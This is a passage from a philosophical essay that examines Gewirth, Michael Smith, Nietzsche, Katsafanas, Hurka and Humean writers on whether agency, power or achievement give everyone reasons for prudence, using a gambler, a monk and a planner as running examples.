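5. So other people ought not to take them from me. In other words, I have a right to them.
6. I claim this right only because I am an agent with purposes, so I must accept that all such agents have it.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)*, "good" in step 2 means only "worth achieving" by whatever standard the person uses. A burglar regards his burglary as good in this sense, and a glutton regards his dinner as good even if he knows it will ruin his health. In a summary that Toddington quotes, Gewirth says that people make these judgments "implicitly," so the argument doesn't require a burglar to think consciously about his rights.

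Gewirth argued from the agent's own point of view, asking what a person who acts has to accept to avoid contradicting himself. He did not infer that people have a right to certain things from the fact that they need them, which would have meant deriving an "ought" from an "is," something Hume had said nobody can do.

Freedom here means controlling what one does by one's own informed and unforced choice. Violence, deception, addiction and compulsive obsession can all take it away. A gambler who can't stop betting lacks this freedom, which Gewirth thinks every agent must regard as necessary.

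Well-being has three levels. Basic well-being is what a person needs to act at all, such as life, health, mental balance, food and shelter. Nonsubtractive well-being is what keeps their ability to act from shrinking. Theft, slander and broken promises harm it. Additive well-being is what makes that ability grow, such as education, income, wealth, self-esteem, prudence, temperance and courage.

The additive list combines several of Rawls's primary goods with Foot's self-regarding virtues. It amounts to general ability, because things qualify for it by increasing what a person can do, whatever that person is trying to do. But the word "necessary" fits this list worst. A person must be alive to pursue any purpose, but the monk pursues his every day without income or wealth. A man whose only purpose tonight is to stay at the card table must be alive and awake and have something to bet with, but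 he doesn't need an education. Rawls's reply that the monk can turn wealth down doesn't help Gewirth, because step 3 requires the monk to regard wealth as a good.

### From needing something to having a right to it

Many critics have attacked step 5. Williams (1985), in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, accepted that a rational agent wants freedom and wants others not to interfere with it, but denied that wanting these things commits anyone to claiming a right. He quoted the egoist Max Stirner, who wrote that a tiger attacking him is in the right, and so is he when he strikes it down, because he is defending himself and not his rights.

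Gewirth replied to this kind of objection that if I deny that I have a right to my freedom, I have to admit that other people may take it away, and so that it is acceptable for me to go without it. This contradicts my earlier claim that I must have it.

But "must" can express a need without expressing a demand on anyone else. A chess player may think "I must keep my queen" without thinking that her opponent ought not to take it. She has no view about what he ought to do beyond following the rules of the game, though she isn't content to let him take it either. Williams similarly said that a person who makes no rule against interference has not thereby made a rule allowing it, since he may not be making rules at all. Alasdair MacIntyre also objected that the idea of a right is new at this point in the argument and needs its own justification.

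Step 6 has a similar problem. If my need for freedom gives me a reason to protect my freedom, consistency requires me to admit that your need gives you a reason to protect yours, but your need doesn't obviously give me a reason to protect your freedom. Korsgaard thinks the argument fails here because Gewirth treats reasons as private to each person. Beyleveld replies that Gewirth didn't assume reasons are private.

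*Gewirthian Prudence, Generic Agency, and Moral Rights* offers a different defense. It argues that a prudent person has to identify with the role of a generic agent, someone considered simply as having purposes, and that in this role she can see that every agent has the same claim. This is partly right, because someone planning a long life can't be sure what she will want at sixty and so has to think of herself as a person with purposes of some kind. But she can accept that she might want anything without thinking of herself as someone who might be any other person.

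The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Beyleveld sorted the objections to these steps into 66 categories and tried to answer all of them. But the argument from usefulness doesn't depend on rights. It only needs Gewirth to be right up to step 3, where everyone who acts has to regard freedom and well-being as good, and Williams's objection doesn't challenge that claim.

### What people must believe and what is true

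Something may not be good even if everyone must regard it as good. Similarly, people deciding what to do must treat several options as open to them, but this doesn't prove that determinism is false. The encyclopedia's article is sympathetic to Gewirth but says that, strictly speaking, he showed only what rational agents must hold.

Gewirth answered that a rational agent ought to do what he is justified in thinking he ought to do, and that this is "what he logically must accept that he ought to do." This is a good answer to someone making a decision, because he can't do better than rely on what he can't consistently reject. It is less convincing to an onlooker who asks whether self-control would really be good for the gambler, because the onlooker learns only what the gambler can't deny without contradicting himself.

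Step 2 also causes trouble later in the argument. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, points out that perverse people can act on considerations that they see as counting against what they do. The gambler may be like this when he places a bet he thinks is worthless. Gewirth can say that he still regards the bet as good in the minimal sense, because he wants to place it. But then what he needs for betting can't be good in any richer sense either, so he only has to want it.

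Gewirth's necessary goods therefore look like conditional goods. They are good if you have some purpose, and everyone who acts has one. This still improves on step 1 of the argument from usefulness, because "some purpose" covers everyone, while "nearly any end" does not. The reasoning works for being alive and being able to choose, but not for savings.

### Smith's ideal agent

Michael Smith, the philosopher who raised the point about perverse people, has tried to derive more from the nature of action by asking what makes someone good at it. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he argued that fully rational people would all come to want the same things for their own sake. He now thinks that argument fails. Two excellent philosophers, one a utilitarian and one not, could each find satisfactory answers to the other's arguments and still want different things. Smith could not say which of them had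 reasoned badly without assuming what he was trying to prove.

Smith set out a new argument in *A constitutivist theory of reasons* (2013). Constitutivists try to derive reasons for action from what it is to be an agent. Smith begins with Judith Jarvis Thomson's observation that some kinds of thing come with their own standard. Anyone who knows what a toaster is knows that a good one browns bread without burning it, and a good burglar reliably steals things without getting caught. Other kinds of thing, such as clouds, have no such standard.

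Smith thinks agents, like toasters, can be better or worse at what they do. An agent forms beliefs about the world and acts on them to get what it wants. Sharks, magpies and babies all count as agents. An ideal agent has the greatest possible ability to know the world and to realize desires in it. Smith (2025), in *The Ethics of Agency*, says that the ideal agent can realize desires "no matter what their content," as far as the world allows. This ability is general, so someone who was very well placed to get what she now wants, but would be helpless if she wanted something else, would not be an ideal agent.

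Smith argues that an ideal agent could not want just anything. A gambler, for example, might want to believe that his horse will win. If he were perfect at getting what he wants, he would believe it whatever the evidence, but if he were perfect at knowing the world, he would believe it only if it were true, so he can't be perfect at both. Smith concluded in 2013 that an ideal agent must also want not to interfere with his own knowledge, and must want this strongly enough to override wishes like the gambler's.

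In later papers, Smith puts more weight on how easily an agent could lose these abilities. What I can do next year depends partly on what I do now. If I keep my abilities only because I happen not to feel like destroying them, I could easily lose them. So an ideal agent must want to keep its abilities and want not to interfere with its later use of them. Other people are also a threat, since they can deceive me, obstruct me, or fail to bring me up properly. Smith concludes that ideal agents live among other ideal agents, all of whom want everyone to have these abilities and want not to interfere with anyone's use of them.

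They also need self-control for when their desires conflict with their judgment. Smith imagines a person who pinches himself whenever he notices that he is about to act against his own judgment, and the pain makes him follow it instead.

According to Smith, ordinary people have reason to do whatever their ideal counterparts would want them to do. Everyone therefore has a reason to help others have these abilities, a reason not to interfere with their use, and beyond that a reason to do whatever they like. The first two reasons hold whatever a person's goals are, and Smith derives more familiar duties from them. For example, a young man promises to meet a friend at the movies, then stays home because he doesn't feel like going. He has left her with a false belief and kept her from spending the evening on something she could have done instead. A father who teaches his daughter that books are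 useless and that she can only get ahead through a powerful man has damaged abilities she would need for almost anything.

The same reasons apply within one life. Smith counts as less than ideal a woman who wants something to be true in the future whether or not she still wants it then, and who sets traps for her later self in case she changes her mind. The monk who wanted a vow he could never take back is doing much the same thing. He might say that binding himself is the most serious use he will ever make of his abilities, and that Smith's ideal rules out the life he wants most. In the 2013 paper, the desire not to interfere overrides the monk's wish. In 2025, Smith weighs the reasons against one another and admits that their weights are vague, so the vow might be acceptable.

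### Missiles and strangers

Michael Bukoski has raised several objections to Smith. Lindeman answers them in *Functional Constitutivism's Misunderstood Resources*, but is not convinced that Smith's project ultimately succeeds.

One objection is that being good at something doesn't always involve staying able to do it. A good missile, for example, blows itself up. Lindeman replies that a missile's job ends when it hits the target, while an agent's job never ends. People want to look after their families and be good neighbors, and they never finish doing these things, so they will always need the abilities that make them agents.

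This seems right about most of what people want, but not everything. A widow who wants above all to finish her husband's dictionary, and ruins her eyes doing it, is more like the missile. Lindeman could say that her job as an agent is to realize her desires in general, and that the dictionary is only one of them. But if the dictionary matters to her far more than anything she might want later, it is hard to see why ruining her eyes to finish it makes her a worse agent.

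Bukoski also asks why a desire to protect one's own future abilities should extend to strangers. Smith had argued in 2013 that the two cases are alike, because I directly control only my present beliefs and desires, and can influence my later ones, like other people's, only from outside. Lindeman relies more on the possibility that an agent might come to need anyone's help, which means that wanting everyone to be able to act makes the agent's own future more secure. The agent is very unlikely ever to need most of these people, but Lindeman points out that an ideal agent must be ready for every possibility, however unlikely.

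But in some possible futures, the stranger she helps grows up to enslave her. If she has to take every possibility into account, she has reason to fear able strangers as well as to want them around. Smith avoids this problem by surrounding his ideal agent with other ideal agents, but the planner and the gambler don't live among ideal agents.

### Why care about being an agent?

Even if Smith is right about what an ideal agent would want, his account faces a question David Enoch raised in 2006: why should anyone care? Enoch imagined a "shmagent," a creature very like an agent but without the aim or capacity that a constitutivist says is essential to agency. If told that it isn't really acting, the shmagent can reply that it is content to do something slightly different. Similarly, the rules of a game give you a reason to make certain moves only if you have some reason to play. Nietzschean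 accounts, which say that all action aims at power, face the same question.

A common reply is that nobody can opt out of being an agent. Someone who asks for a reason to be one is already thinking about what to do, which is something agents do. But being unable to opt out of an activity doesn't show that it is worth doing well. A prisoner whose guards make him play chess every evening may have no reason to care about winning.

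*The Shmagency Question* (2015) argues that philosophers have greatly overestimated Enoch's objection because both sides have misunderstood where the authority of agency's standard comes from. Smith's theory suggests one source. On his theory, what a person has reason to do is simply a matter of what their ideal counterpart would want. Someone who asks for a reason to care about being an agent is therefore asking what that counterpart would want, and the theory has an answer. Enoch's later chapter *Constitutivism* acknowledges that, if Smith is right, his view is better placed to meet such objections than earlier versions of constitutivism.

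But this moves the dispute to Smith's account of reasons, which Bukoski complains uses "ideal" in two senses. An ideal agent may be one that best meets the standard for agents, as an ideal burglar best meets the standard for burglars, or it may be a fully rational version of me, whose advice I have reason to take. Lindeman tries to connect the two by arguing that if my fully rational counterpart had no desire to protect her own thinking, she could easily damage her ability to form true beliefs, including beliefs about what is worth wanting. She would then be right only by luck, just as if she were badly informed. This is a good argument for a desire to protect one's own judgment, but it is harder to see how wanting strangers to thrive would keep her from making mistakes about what is good for me.

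### Lives above the minimum

If these replies all succeed, they show that everyone has reason to want the abilities they need in order to act. This counts against the gambler if he has lost control of his betting or staked the money he needs for food, because he has then damaged something he needs for any purpose, including further betting. The monk and the planner both avoid this damage.

The arguments are much less useful for comparisons above that level. Gewirth ranked goods by how much people need them in order to act, which is why saving a drowning child matters more than keeping one's clothes dry. This ranking puts food ahead of savings, but it doesn't show that a person with large savings lives better than one with modest savings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the possibility that consistency in choosing means is only a standard of proper functioning, and that this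 standard gives nobody a reason to meet it. If so, even someone who can't help being an agent could ask why he should be an excellent one when being a passable one gets him what he wants.

Gewirth turned to whole lives in *Self-Fulfillment* (1998). He distinguished satisfying one's deepest desires from making the best of oneself, which he thought meant using one's freedom and well-being as effectively as possible while respecting other people's rights. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person does this by choosing a few major goals and trying to meet the standards of some occupation, such as electrician, athlete or philosopher, rather than by achieving as many goals as possible. Prudence helps show which ends are "most worth pursuing" given one's abilities and aspirations. A gambler who became a disciplined professional poker player might count as making the best of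 himself. But whether he has chosen well depends on what poker is worth and what else he could have done, and he can't learn either of these from the fact that he needs freedom and health to play.

Smith is more openly permissive. He says that once people have met their duties to help and not interfere, how to live is "up to each of us," and even ideal agents may live very differently from one another. He does rank agents, and the planner presumably ranks above the monk, because she could realize a wider range of desires if she came to have them. But ranking agents doesn't rank their lives, and Smith also ranks parasites by how well they feed on their hosts. Learning that he was a less capable agent than the planner because he could never win an election would give the monk no reason to regret his vow.

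## Power and achievement as what makes a life good

Some philosophers go further than Smith and hold that being able to achieve one's ends, and achieving them, is part of living well, not only a means to other things. On this view, a woman who teaches herself to build a boat has gained something even if she never sails it, and the monk may have lost something by his vow, whether or not he minds. Friedrich Nietzsche seemed to defend such a view in his writing on power in the 1880s, and Thomas Hurka later developed a more systematic version focused on achievement.

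### What Nietzsche meant by power

In *The Antichrist* (1888), Nietzsche wrote that the good is whatever heightens the feeling of power, the will to power and power itself, and described happiness as "the feeling that power increases – that a resistance is overcome." Miyasaki (2015), in *The Equivocal Use of Power in Nietzsche's Failed Anti-Egalitarianism*, argues that Nietzsche cared most about the feeling of power, but points out that people can have it by mistake. A gambler who has won four hands in a row may feel unstoppable, yet be deeper in debt than ever within days.

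Other interpreters define power by what a person does. Katsafanas's *Review of John Richardson, Nietzsche's Values* (2021) discusses two of the main proposals. John Richardson takes power to be "growth in control," which means making a force that opposed one's activity serve it instead, as when a party leader wins over her fiercest rival and has him run her campaign. Bernard Reginster takes the will to power to be a will to the activity of overcoming resistance. A man who solves an equally easy crossword every morning meets Reginster's criterion because he overcomes a little resistance each day, but he doesn't meet Richardson's because he never grows.

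Katsafanas thinks Richardson's definition is too narrow, because a person can spend years learning to write a novel or climb a mountain, and clearly grow, without controlling anyone else's will. He mentions a proposal by Ian Dunkle that covers both kinds of case. Dunkle proposes that an activity expresses the will to power if the person overcomes more resistance by doing it than by not doing it, or if it is part of an upward trend in how much resistance they overcome.

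None of these definitions matches general ability. In *Normativity and the Will to Power*, Andrew Huddleston distinguishes between overcoming obstacles, having the capacities to bring about one's goals, and being in the position of someone who has succeeded and knows it. The planner's health and savings are capacities, and she could have plenty of both without spending her evenings on anything difficult. Huddleston also mentions a being who instantly gets whatever it wishes for. We would normally call it all-powerful, but it never overcomes anything, so on Reginster's definition it seems to have no power.

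The monk does surprisingly well by comparison, since he fasts, gets up in the dark to pray, and fights his own temper. Yet Nietzsche fiercely criticized religious ascetics. Katsafanas reads him as objecting that renunciation wears down their ability to keep overcoming resistance, or to grow by doing so. That may be true of a hermit who starves himself into illness, but it is much less obviously true of a monk who still nurses the sick at seventy.

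### Katsafanas's argument that every action aims at power

Even if everyone wanted power, it wouldn't follow that power is worth wanting. According to Katsafanas, Richardson answers that a person's ruling drive is their true self, so they obey themselves when they pursue power. Katsafanas replies that some people's ruling drives really do aim at renunciation. He adds that discovering a deep motive can be a reason to get rid of it. For example, if a man realizes that what he took for love was jealousy and possessiveness, he has no reason to become more jealous.

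Katsafanas instead offers a constitutivist argument, set out at length in *Agency and the Foundations of Ethics* (2013). Like Smith, he looks for a standard in the nature of action. His argument goes roughly like this.

1. Whenever people act, they aim to encounter and overcome resistance while pursuing some end.
2. If a person aims at something, they have a reason to do what achieves it.
3. So everyone who acts has a reason to seek and overcome resistance.
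4. Nobody can act without this aim, so nobody can escape the reason by changing their other goals.

Step 1 rests on a theory about human drives. Katsafanas defines a drive as a disposition to keep up some form of activity, rather than to reach a result and stop. For example, a competitive runner wants to race, not just to have won, and would be disappointed if everyone else stayed home. He treats it as an empirical fact that humans act from such drives, and allows that very different creatures might not.

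*Rescuing Nietzsche from Constitutivism* explains that Katsafanas set out to justify goal-independent claims, and this conclusion is one of them. He also uses power to test other values. If a morality treats all struggle as an evil and comfort as the point of life, it gives people reasons to avoid what they already seek whenever they act. Katsafanas thinks they should revise such values. He compares the aim of power to seeing in three dimensions, which people do whether they like it or not. They can choose only whether to pursue the aim wholeheartedly or in conflict with themselves.

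Many ordinary actions don't seem to aim at resistance. In a review of *Agency and the Foundations of Ethics*, Alex Silk gives the example of watching a lowbrow sitcom. Katsafanas answers that the viewer still has to pay attention, hold himself up on the couch, and resist the desire to do something else. Huddleston replies that meeting an obstacle is different from aiming at it. A pilot may have to fly through clouds without aiming at them. Huddleston, who is very nearsighted, leaves his glasses in the same place every night because he does not want a challenge in the morning, but he turns up the resistance when he uses a rowing machine. He adds that someone sipping iced tea on a porch in the spring sunshine does not seem to be after power in any sense. In *The Foundations of Agency*, Leffler (2016) goes further and argues that some actions aim to avoid resistance.

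Katsafanas can say that resting on the porch is part of a larger action that aims at resistance, such as getting through a hard month's work. But Silk points out that living one's whole life could count as an action too. Nearly everyone seeks some challenge in their life, so by this reasoning even sipping tea would aim at power, and we would learn almost nothing about an action from the claim that it aims at power.

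The argument also has to show that more power is better, since the sitcom viewer already overcomes a little resistance. Katsafanas holds that action has a second built-in aim, to be something the person would still approve of if they knew everything that led to it. He argues that because the will to power contributes to every action, people are committed to approving of it, and that they can't justifiably approve of an aim but decline to fulfill it as far as possible. Silk answers that a person can approve of making money without wanting as much money as possible. People can also approve of an action but reject one of the motives behind it, as when a man is glad he became a doctor but ashamed that he did it to spite his brother.

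Huddleston has another objection that would apply even if step 1 were true. He imagines economists who fill the air with a potion that makes everyone maximize the satisfaction of their preferences in everything they do. Nobody could then aim at anything else, but few people would conclude that the potion had shown them what is worth doing. Enoch's question about why anyone should care about being an agent applies here too, because we would also need some further reason to endorse a drive that evolution put into us.

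Katsafanas has since described his view more modestly, as showing that power is an aim people can't give up. This might still give the gambler some reason to take on something harder than the next bet, but it falls well short of showing that a life with more power is a better life.

### Whether Nietzsche was offering a standard at all

Brian Leiter doubts that Nietzsche meant to give an objective standard. On his reading, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nietzsche's Moral and Political Philosophy*, Nietzsche valued human greatness intensely but did not think any fact made his evaluations more correct than his opponents'.

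Part of the case is that the passages where Nietzsche calls power an objective measure of value come from notebooks he never published. By the spring of 1887, he had discarded the most famous passage on the subject, which says that the world is will to power "and nothing besides." In the books he did publish, he complains that some people and institutions lack the will to power, which would be impossible if every action expressed it. *Ecce Homo*, in which he reviews his earlier books, hardly mentions the will to power.

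Leiter also thinks the argument for power as a standard would repeat a mistake that critics find in John Stuart Mill. Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that people show something is desirable by desiring it, just as they show a thing is visible by seeing it. But "visible" means that people can see a thing, while "desirable" means that they ought to desire it. The argument for power improves if we add the premise that nothing can be valuable for a person unless they can care about it. Then, if people could care only about power, anything valuable for them would have to be power. But people care about other things too. This objection doesn't apply to Katsafanas, who says that power is one aim of every action, not the only one.

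Katsafanas thinks it takes "a certain kind of willful ignorance" to read Nietzsche's later books without seeing that he judges values by whether they serve life. Leiter agrees that Nietzsche talks this way, but thinks he means the lives of exceptional people. Nietzsche's favorite examples were Goethe, Beethoven, Napoleon and himself. Such people keep to themselves, devote their lives to a single great project, recover from setbacks, revere themselves, and would gladly live their whole lives over again. Nietzsche often described such preferences as matters of taste, and wrote that nature is "always value-less."

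Nietzsche was also suspicious of claims that something is good for everyone. He made fun of Cornaro, an Italian writer who had lived to a great age on very little food and recommended his diet to the public. According to Nietzsche, Cornaro had an unusually slow metabolism and became sick when he ate more, so his advice was bad for people with different metabolisms. Nietzsche thought the same about moralities, and would expect self-denial, for example, to help some people and ruin others. This is awkward for anyone who cites him to support the argument from usefulness.

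In 1973, Foot suggested a middle position, on which Nietzsche appealed to a widely shared admiration for strong and independent people, rather like admiration for works of art. Leiter replies that Nietzsche saw morality as a weapon that weak people invented to hold such individuals down, so he could not have expected everyone to welcome their success. People can admire and resent the same person, but if most of them would rather see Beethoven fail, their admiration is poor evidence that a life like his is best.

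### Measuring achievement

Hurka's *Perfectionism* (1993) claims that some lives are objectively better than others. Perfectionists hold that a good life develops human nature to a high degree. For Hurka, this includes physical health, knowledge, and the rational pursuit of goals. He counts success as an achievement only if the person had good grounds for expecting it, so a gambler who wins on a long shot has achieved very little.

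Hurka wanted to measure the quality of achievements without first deciding which ends are worthwhile. One measure is extent, meaning how far an end reaches across time and people. Ending malaria in a province has a greater extent than having a pleasant lunch. The other is the end's place in a hierarchy, meaning how many of a person's other ends serve it. He used similar measures for knowledge, where a law of physics ranks above an isolated fact because it covers more cases and explains more of what a person knows.

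Suppose the monk and the planner each achieve seven ends. The monk's main end is to keep the abbey's infirmary open for forty years, which he does by growing medicinal herbs and training nurses. He grows the herbs by draining a field and saving seed, and he trains the nurses by writing a manual and teaching the novices to read it. The planner runs a marathon after following a training schedule, learns Italian by attending a class, and pays off her house by keeping a budget. She also reads all of Dickens. A simple scoring method gives one point for each end achieved and another for each end that serves it, directly or indirectly.

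| Ends achieved | Ends serving each | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Monk: infirmary | 6 | 7 |
| Monk: herbs, nurses | 2 | 6 |
| Monk: field, seed, manual, reading lessons | 0 | 4 |
| **Monk's total** | | **17** |
| Planner: marathon, Italian, house | 1 | 6 |
| Planner: schedule, class, budget, Dickens | 0 | 4 |
| **Planner's total** | | **10** |

The monk is also ahead on extent, because his infirmary treats thousands of people over four decades, while the marathon takes one woman one morning. Yet the planner has far more general ability, because she could have run an infirmary, while he could never have bought a house. So a theory that values achievement can rank the two lives differently from one that values being able to achieve things.

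Small changes in how we describe the ends would change the totals. If the planner replaces her training schedule with twenty weekly targets, her score rises from 10 to 48 even if she runs no farther. Any serious use of the hierarchy measure therefore needs a rule for telling one end from another. It also needs a way to weigh hierarchy against extent, since one can be high while the other is low, as when a person pays for a village well with a single check or spends years on an intricate model railway that nobody else sees.

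The score leaves out enjoyment, and it includes friendship only if someone has made it a goal. A researcher who spends thirty years seeking a cure and narrowly fails gets no credit for the goal that mattered most to her. The score also rewards unity. Nietzsche admired unity too, and praised the great man's "long logic in all of his activity." But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Kant's work was extraordinarily unified as well, and Nietzsche called him a "catastrophic spider."

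### Pointless and cruel projects

A monk who builds an infirmary would get the same score on Hurka's measure of hierarchy if he built a matchstick cathedral instead. Rawls's man who counts blades of grass might also score well if he organized his counting thoroughly enough. Hurka can reply that trivial ends usually have little extent, because they concern only something like the grass on one lawn. That answers the ordinary case, but not the case of a man who runs a thirty-year census of the grass on three continents.

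Hurka could also accept some of these results. In "Games and the Good" (2006), he drew on Bernard Suits's account of games as voluntary attempts to overcome unnecessary obstacles. Getting a ball into a hole is worthless in itself, but Hurka argued that doing it under the rules of golf can be an achievement because it is difficult. Many people will agree about golf and chess, and some will extend this to the matchstick cathedral. It is harder to believe that the cathedral is as good an achievement as the infirmary. To explain why it isn't, we would have to say that healing people matters more than gluing matches, and the formal measures were supposed to let us avoid judgments of that kind.

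Cruel projects are a more serious problem for the view that power and achievement make a life good. Huddleston describes a killer who carefully plots a series of murders, looking for feistier victims and more bystanders to make the task harder. Silk borrows from Susan Wolf the case of JoJo, a dictator's son who wholeheartedly shares his father's sadistic values. Both men could overcome a great deal of resistance, and JoJo's ends could affect millions of people.

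Katsafanas replies that power gives people only one kind of reason, which other reasons can outweigh. Huddleston challenges this with a harmless case in which a person can spend an hour either trying to eat as many hot chicken wings as possible or catching up with an old friend. Eating the wings involves more resistance, but seeing the friend is the better choice. If that is right, something other than power makes friendship worth more, and Katsafanas's theory doesn't explain what. JoJo is a further problem because he may lack the values that are supposed to outweigh power.

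Under Hurka's theory, each person should promote everyone's achievements, not just their own. Murder is wrong under this theory because it ends all the projects the victims had left. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Hurka finds a very different principle in Nietzsche, whose goal would be "the greatest lifetime value of the single most perfect individual," apparently whatever it costs the rest. But even under Hurka's impartial theory, a murderer can still have an impressive achievement to his credit. In *Virtue, Vice, and Value* (2001), Hurka argued that loving what is evil is itself evil, so he can count the murderer's delight against the murderer's life. This addition seems sensible, but it depends on what the murderer aims at, not on how far his aim reaches or how well he has organized it.

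JoJo also has power over other people, while the planner's Italian gives her only the power to do something. Miyasaki argues that Nietzsche shifted between these two ideas. Power as superiority grows when others become weaker, so not everyone can have it. Power as the overcoming of resistance needs opponents of roughly equal strength. Huddleston, for instance, wants to play squash against someone near his own level because an easy win isn't much fun. If power means overcoming resistance, JoJo makes his own life worse by crushing everyone who might have stood up to him. Hurka's extent measure doesn't distinguish the two kinds of power, since a vaccination campaign and a reign of terror can affect the same number of people.

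### A good that leaves a person cold

Suppose someone shows the planner the two scores and tells her she would have lived better running the infirmary. She follows the arithmetic but feels nothing. Peter Railton argued in "Facts and Values" (1986) that what is good for a person must be something they would find at least somewhat attractive if they were rational and aware, because otherwise their own good could be completely alien to them. Leiter considered adding a similar principle to Mill's argument, that nothing is valuable for someone who can't care about it.

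Katsafanas would reply that everyone already cares about power and shows it whenever they act. But that depends on step 1, and the man on the porch with his iced tea is a reason to doubt it. Hurka answers the objection differently. He distinguished perfection from well-being, so on his view achievement can make a life better without making it better for the person who lives it. Railton's principle then doesn't apply. But step 3 of the argument from usefulness was about what is good for people, and the planner can accept that her life contains less perfection while denying that she is worse off.

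Defenders of achievement can also point out that the principle only requires that a person could come to care. A depressed pianist may feel nothing when she plays, but music can still be good for her because she would love it again if she recovered. Katsafanas describes a religious ascetic who feels only guilt and disgust about sex but might come to value it if he gave up some of his beliefs. A gambler bored by everything except the next bet may never have finished anything difficult, and might be proud if he did. Most people seem able to care about doing hard things well, so achievement can be good for most people by this test. But old friends and iced tea pass the test just as easily, so achievement is one good thing among several, not the measure of a whole life.

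Nick Land, a British philosopher, holds the extreme view that the only real ends are the drives that the computer scientist Steve Omohundro expected in almost any advanced AI, such as self-preservation, efficiency and acquiring resources. According to a passage that Pollack quotes in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, these drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes," because nature creates final ends only by exaggerating means. But even if parents' love began as a means of passing on genes, most parents now love their children for their own sake. Jessica Taylor, in *Book Review: Xenosystems*, finds Land overconfident. Taylor expects thinking and learning more to change what people value, but not to lead everyone to the same ends.

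## The view that such claims stay conditional on each person's goals

Rawls, Foot, Gewirth and Hurka all looked for a standard that would apply to the gambler no matter what he wanted. Many philosophers influenced by David Hume think there is no such standard. They accept as an objective fact that saving money makes it easier to raise children. But they think a person has a reason to save only if they want children or something else that money would help them get.

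### What the facts leave open

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume wrote that it is not "contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the ..." He thought that reason discovers what is true or false, and a desire can't be false because it doesn't describe anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a driver who stays on 95 North because he thinks it goes to Memphis. Hume would call the driver's belief unreasonable, but not his intention to stay on the road. Some scholars conclude that Hume didn't believe in reasons for action at all, but most of his modern followers accept that people have reasons to do what gets them what they want.

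In *Facts, Values, and Norms*, Railton (2003) describes a roof that collapses under snow, after which someone explains that the rafters ought to have been two-by-eights, not two-by-sixes. This "ought" is shorthand for a conditional claim that if a roof of that design is to hold that much snow, it needs thicker rafters. People leave the condition unstated because everyone who builds a house wants the roof to stay up. But a stage designer who needs a roof to collapse during a play ought, by the same engineering principles, to use thinner rafters. Even if no such designers were left and everyone wanted thick rafters, the advice to use them would still depend on wanting the roof to stay up.

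Followers of Hume can say the same about self-control. People recommend it without an "if" because almost everyone has some goal that it serves. They can still criticize the gambler for misjudging the odds and wrecking nearly everything he says he wants, but they cannot tell a man who wants ruin above all else that he is making a mistake.

Railton extends the point to justice, using Hume's "sensible knave," who cheats whenever it benefits him. The knave fully understands justice and relies on the difference between honest and dishonest people when he plans his frauds. He can admit that his attitude is unjust and add, "But what is that to me?" Justice may therefore be an objective standard that applies to him without giving him a reason to be just, much as Foot held in 1972.

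### Reasons a person could reach

In *Internal and external reasons*, Bernard Williams argued that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation, starting from what they already care about, could motivate them to do it. He called this starting point the person's "subjective motivational set." It includes loyalties, projects and emotional reactions as well as desires, and none of these has to be selfish.

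Deliberation has to correct false beliefs. A man who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin thinks he has a reason to drink it, but he doesn't. Deliberation can also use imagination. If the gambler pictured a year without creditors in enough detail, he might find that he wanted it more than another night at the tables, and if so, he already has a reason to stop.

Williams tested the idea on Owen Wingrave, a character in a story by Henry James. Owen's family insist that he must join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers, but Owen hates everything about military life. The family might say that Owen has a reason to enlist regardless of what he wants, and Williams argues against this claim.

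1. If something is a reason for a person to act, they could act for that reason, and it would then help to explain what they did.
2. A reason that holds whatever Owen wants can't by itself explain why he enlists, because it held equally when he had no wish to.
3. So Owen would have to come to believe that family honor is a reason to enlist, and be motivated as a result.
4. If the reason was there all along, he must be able to reach this new motive by thinking correctly, not just by getting carried away by his family's speeches.
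5. But he has to start thinking from something he already cares about. If that leads him to enlist, he had an ordinary reason from the start. If it doesn't, correct thinking won't get him there.

Williams concluded that claims about reasons like the family's are false, confused, or a misleading way of saying something else. Critics can still call a person cruel, selfish or imprudent, but Williams called it "bluff" to add that he is irrational when nothing he cares about supports what they want him to do. He accepted that someone who needs medicine but has no interest in being well, even after full deliberation and with no false beliefs, has no reason to take it. He added that we very seldom know that a person has no such interest, and usually suspect that at some level the person wants to be well.

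Christine Korsgaard objected in 1986 that this argument doesn't show how much correct thinking can achieve. If prudence is part of thinking correctly, then anyone who can think correctly can reach prudent conclusions, whatever they want. John McDowell attacked step 4, arguing that a man with a bad upbringing might come to see what matters through something like a conversion rather than reasoning. This is plausible for some conversions, but Owen's family could say the same if their speeches worked. McDowell needs a way to tell conversions that improve someone's judgment from those that worsen it, and it is hard to find one without first deciding what matters.

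### Caligula and the man who ignores Tuesdays

Sharon Street defends a similar view by considering the most repellent people it might apply to. Guardo's *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality* quotes her definition: something is a reason for a person when the judgment that it is one withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of that person's other judgments about reasons. The gambler fails this test when he says that nothing matters more than clearing his debts and then places a bet. But a version of the Roman emperor Caligula might pass it. If he values torture above all else, and all his judgments fit together, Street accepts that he has conclusive reason to torture people for fun.

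On her view, we can still call him cruel, and our own values give us excellent reasons to stop him. But we can't say he is mistaken about his own reasons in the way he could be mistaken about how many legions he has.

Street also discusses Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony on Tuesday over much milder pain on Wednesday, which Parfit thought plainly irrational. Street thinks he seems less irrational when we imagine him in detail. She describes someone called Indy, who becomes detached from pain every Tuesday, rather like a Buddhist monk walking on hot coals.

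*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) replies that Indy may not really suffer on Tuesdays, in which case he is only avoiding suffering like everyone else. To test this, suppose a machine can make him fully experience either intense suffering on Tuesday, perhaps by making him believe it is Wednesday, or moderate suffering on Wednesday. If he picks the moderate suffering, he does care about suffering on Tuesdays. If he picks the intense suffering, he seems as irrational as Parfit said. Street could still call choosing the intense suffering strange but not mistaken. This is hard to accept, because Indy will desperately want the machine to stop once it starts. A follower of Hume can use that desire to criticize the choice, but Indy doesn't have it when he chooses.

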